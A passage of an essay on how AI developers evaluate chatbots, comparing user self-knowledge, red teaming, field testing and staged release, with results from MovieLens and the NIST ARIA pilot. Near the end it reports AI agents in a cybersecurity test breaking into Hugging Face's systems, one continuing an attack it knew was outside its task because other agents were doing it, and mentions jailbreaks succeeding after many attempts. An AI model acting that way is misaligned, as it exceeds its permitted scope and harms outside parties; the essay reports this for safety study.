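
*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how much people know about their own tastes that records of their ratings lack. It used data from MovieLens, a website that recommends films. In 2023 and 2024 the website asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and in 551 cases the member later rated the film. Members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the website's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for models that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings.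 Adding the members' guesses to all the machine predictions reduced the squared error by 26 per cent.

The test largely supported Hayek's view, but where the models had plenty of data, as with old, heavily rated films, they predicted ratings at least as well as members did. Members were right 72 per cent of the time about which of two films a member would prefer, and the trained models were right 64 to 67 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking people was also inefficient, since they ignored 98.8 per cent of three million prompts.

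This suggests that asking users is most worthwhile where a chatbot developer has little data, such as on rare languages, unusual jobs or new features. Chen and colleagues also found that members' earlier guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film in question, so a general survey about AI is probably a poor substitute for a question about a particular answer. But only 2 per cent of the 26,020 guesses led to a rating the researchers could use. Films are also an easy case, because people know whether they enjoyed a film, while someone given bad tax advice may not find out for years.

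### What stays outside the record

The replies to Hayek are convincing for failures that show up in the text of a conversation, but weaker when the harm happens elsewhere. A patient who follows bad advice may never return to the conversation, and a request for help with an essay doesn't show whether it is a student's homework. *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for accurate summaries of news stories, then adds misleading context before posting them. An AI judge could review the whole conversation and correctly find nothing wrong.

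The essay also points out that investigators have an easier job than the model, because they can examine hundreds of requests from one account and use a real attack as evidence of what its owner intended. This helps catch organised misuse, but only after it has begun. It's unlikely to help a patient whose account contains one ordinary question about a headache.

Harms that develop slowly are hard to find even when a company stores every conversation. A teenager who uses a chatbot to rehearse every difficult conversation might be less able to handle one without it a year later, and no single reply would be the cause. People who are harmed without ever using the system, such as a tenant whose landlord used a chatbot to write a threatening letter, may leave no record.

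Developers must also decide which failures to count before they can measure failure rates. Users' tacit knowledge and knowledge of their own circumstances matter most at this stage. For example, disabled people identified pity as a harm in their work with Microsoft. Before that, a developer could have measured hundreds of failure rates accurately without including it.

What developers should measure may also change after release. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that AI systems can alter the values by which people judge them. If millions of people get used to AI agents making decisions for them, they may stop objecting to behaviour that would have alarmed them before. A developer who relies on complaints would see fewer of them and might conclude that the product had improved. Großmann adds that systems that behave well separately can cause harm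 together, which no test of a single system would reveal.

Hayek's argument shows that a developer can't learn everything relevant before release, but it doesn't show that testing is useless. How much the developer can learn depends on the kind of knowledge.

### Which methods capture which knowledge

The ratings in this table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Method | Faults users notice and can report | Facts only the user has | Tacit knowledge | Harm users don't notice |
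|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Partial: testers find many of the same faults, but not how common they are | Poor: testers have to invent the circumstances | Poor: most testers lack the users' experience | Partial: experts can recognise a dangerous answer |
| Staff judgement | Partial: staff use the model daily, but often for coding | Poor: few employees live like the users most at risk | Partial: staff know how a model should feel, but not how a patient would react | Partial: experienced staff may dislike flattery that users enjoy |
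| A/B test | Good for common faults, because ratings fall | Poor: a rating leaves out the user's circumstances | Partial: choices reflect unspoken reactions but not the reasons | Poor: users may prefer the harmful version |
| Simulated users | Partial: they can repeat known problems, but are too patient | Poor: they know only what the developer or a model has made up | Poor: they imitate what people have written | Partial: a judge can check answers that the simulated user accepts |
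| Participatory red teaming | Good, but only for groups that take part | Partial: members bring their own circumstances, but there are few of them | Good: members can follow up a reply that feels wrong | Partial: members notice harms that outsiders miss, but not all of them |
| Ratings and complaints | Good for obvious faults, although few users report them | Partial: a written complaint may explain what happened | Poor: a click gives no reason | Poor: users can't report what they haven't noticed |
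| Analysis of real conversations | Good: the text often shows annoyance that users didn't report | Partial: judges see only what users typed | Partial: users' corrections hint at what they expected | Partial: judges can find errors in the text, but not later consequences |
| Deployment simulation | Partial: it estimates the rates of known faults, sometimes with large errors | Partial: the openings contain what users typed | Poor: the user can't react to the new answer | Partial: judges can spot an error in one answer, but not a slow harm |

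No method is rated "good" for facts that only the user has, so developers must handle these mainly through product design. For instance, a chatbot can tell users which missing fact would change its answer.

Developers can also help users notice errors they would otherwise miss, but they have to check that the remedy works. Vishwarupe and colleagues instructed three models to help users check the models' answers. They collected 180 transcripts under these and other instructions, and raters scored the conversations without knowing which instructions the model had received. The instructions to help users check answers raised one model's rating to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's.

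### Three tests of the same applications

A direct way to compare methods is to use them on the same product. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the ARIA pilot, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, which planned meals, planned trips, or discussed television series without giving away the plot.

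NIST used three kinds of test. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed script. The meal planner's script asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then for versions suitable for a vegetarian, someone with nut allergies and someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, testers tried to make the planner include forbidden ingredients or withhold recipes it should have given. In field testing, people planned a meal around their own diet or preferences, then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators assessed the conversations from all three tests.

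In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report that 457 people enrolled in an online red-teaming exercise open to any adult living in the United States. They argue that in-house red teams have poor coverage because their members are too alike, know too much about the system, and rely on the developer's list of harms instead of one that users might write. This is plausible, but they report no comparison with an in-house team.

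Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, published results for three applications, based on 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk that an application will be inaccurate or unreliable:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
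| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A company that had used only the script would have thought the trip planner almost faultless and the meal planner much worse than its users found it. To explain the meal planner's results, Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators saw, the application may have struggled with scripted prompts, or the script may not have resembled real use.

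The first explanation is probably not the main one, because the gap remains in scores that exclude users' opinions. The detailed scores in NIST (2025) include five questions that annotators answered about all three kinds of test. On those questions alone, the meal planner averages 6.30 in model testing, 3.41 in red teaming and 2.84 in field testing. The largest difference was on basic functioning, where the planner scored 9.00 with the script and 1.88 with field testers, so the script probably caused much of the trouble.

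The television guide's results are different. On the same five questions, its field-testing score falls from 4.29 to 2.88. The published score was higher mainly because field testers found the guide unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. Annotators who read the conversations did not rate it as badly, though they were answering different questions. This fits the idea that users know things that readers of their conversations can't see. Annotators also had trouble deciding whether an application had broken its rules. Before NIST calibrated their answers, they chose "unable to determine" in 111 of their 741 answers to that question.

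The samples were small, and the published scores have no margins of error. NIST also warns against comparing the applications, because each did a different task. The pilot is better evidence that the choice of method can change the result than that any particular method is right.

The field testers' questionnaire asked how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. Measuring actual harm would also require asking them a day or two later whether they had cooked it and how they felt. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends field tests with thousands of people in a protected setting before release. Developers would find it hard to train a model to pass such a test, because nobody can predict what thousands of people will ask. The manual NIST published in September 2026 for planning evaluations like ARIA should make larger ones easier to organise.

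### Learning by releasing

If some knowledge appears only when people use a system, a developer has to learn it by releasing the system in stages, which is often called iterative deployment. This approach responds to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can't reliably predict a technology's consequences until it is widely used, but by then it is hard to change. A gradual release lets the developer find faults while few people depend on the product, and it gives schools, doctors and regulators some time to adapt.

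The rule of three shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the first 10,000 conversations contain no serious failures, and the developer then allows 100,000. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, which would mean about 30 failures in the second stage. If those 100,000 also contain none and the developer allows a million, the limit on the rate falls to 0.003 per cent, which again means about 30 failures. After a stage with no failures, the next could therefore contain up to about 30 if it is ten times as large, or about 6 if it is twice as large.

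Thirty failures may be acceptable if each is a rude reply or a lost paragraph, because the developer can apologise and fix the model, but not if a single failure could kill many people. To keep the expected number of failures below 0.01, the next stage would have to be 1/300 the size of the failure-free sample before it, so a developer relying only on this evidence could never widen access.

These calculations also assume that the people in one stage resemble those in the next. Early users are often business partners or enthusiasts, so a first stage without problems is little evidence that the system is safe for a fifteen-year-old who gets access in the third. Once the system has passed its safety tests, a small random share of ordinary users would be more representative. Stages also have to be long enough, because a week without complaints is no evidence about emotional dependence that takes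 six months to develop.

The main objection to learning by release is that some harm is irreversible. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o within days, but no company can recall a model after publishing its weights, because other people will have copies. A company also can't take back instructions for a weapon. Limiting the number of users helps less against attackers, since one person can do great damage and keep trying. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in real use.

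Serious harm can also happen before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes reasoning in which one agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because other agents were doing it. A plan that begins with the first group of customers would have started too late to prevent this.

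Supporters of gradual release can reply that keeping a system in the laboratory also has drawbacks, since people go without its benefits and the developer doesn't learn about problems that only real use would reveal. That is a good reason to release a writing assistant in stages, but not to release a system that might help someone start an epidemic, because the developer would be learning from the deaths of people who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

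For the most serious dangers, a developer needs evidence it can gather before a failure happens. It can measure what the model can do without safeguards, run uplift trials with harmless tasks, and forecast the probability that queries will elicit dangerous behavior. It can then limit access to the riskiest abilities to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. All of these methods can be wrong. If a forecast is often off by a factor of ten, the developer needs a safety margin much larger than a factor of ten.

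Before each stage, the developer should write down which harms it is looking for, how long they would take to appear, how quickly it could withdraw the system, and how much damage could happen first. If withdrawing the system would not undo the damage, finding no harm in the previous stage isn't enough to justify the next one.
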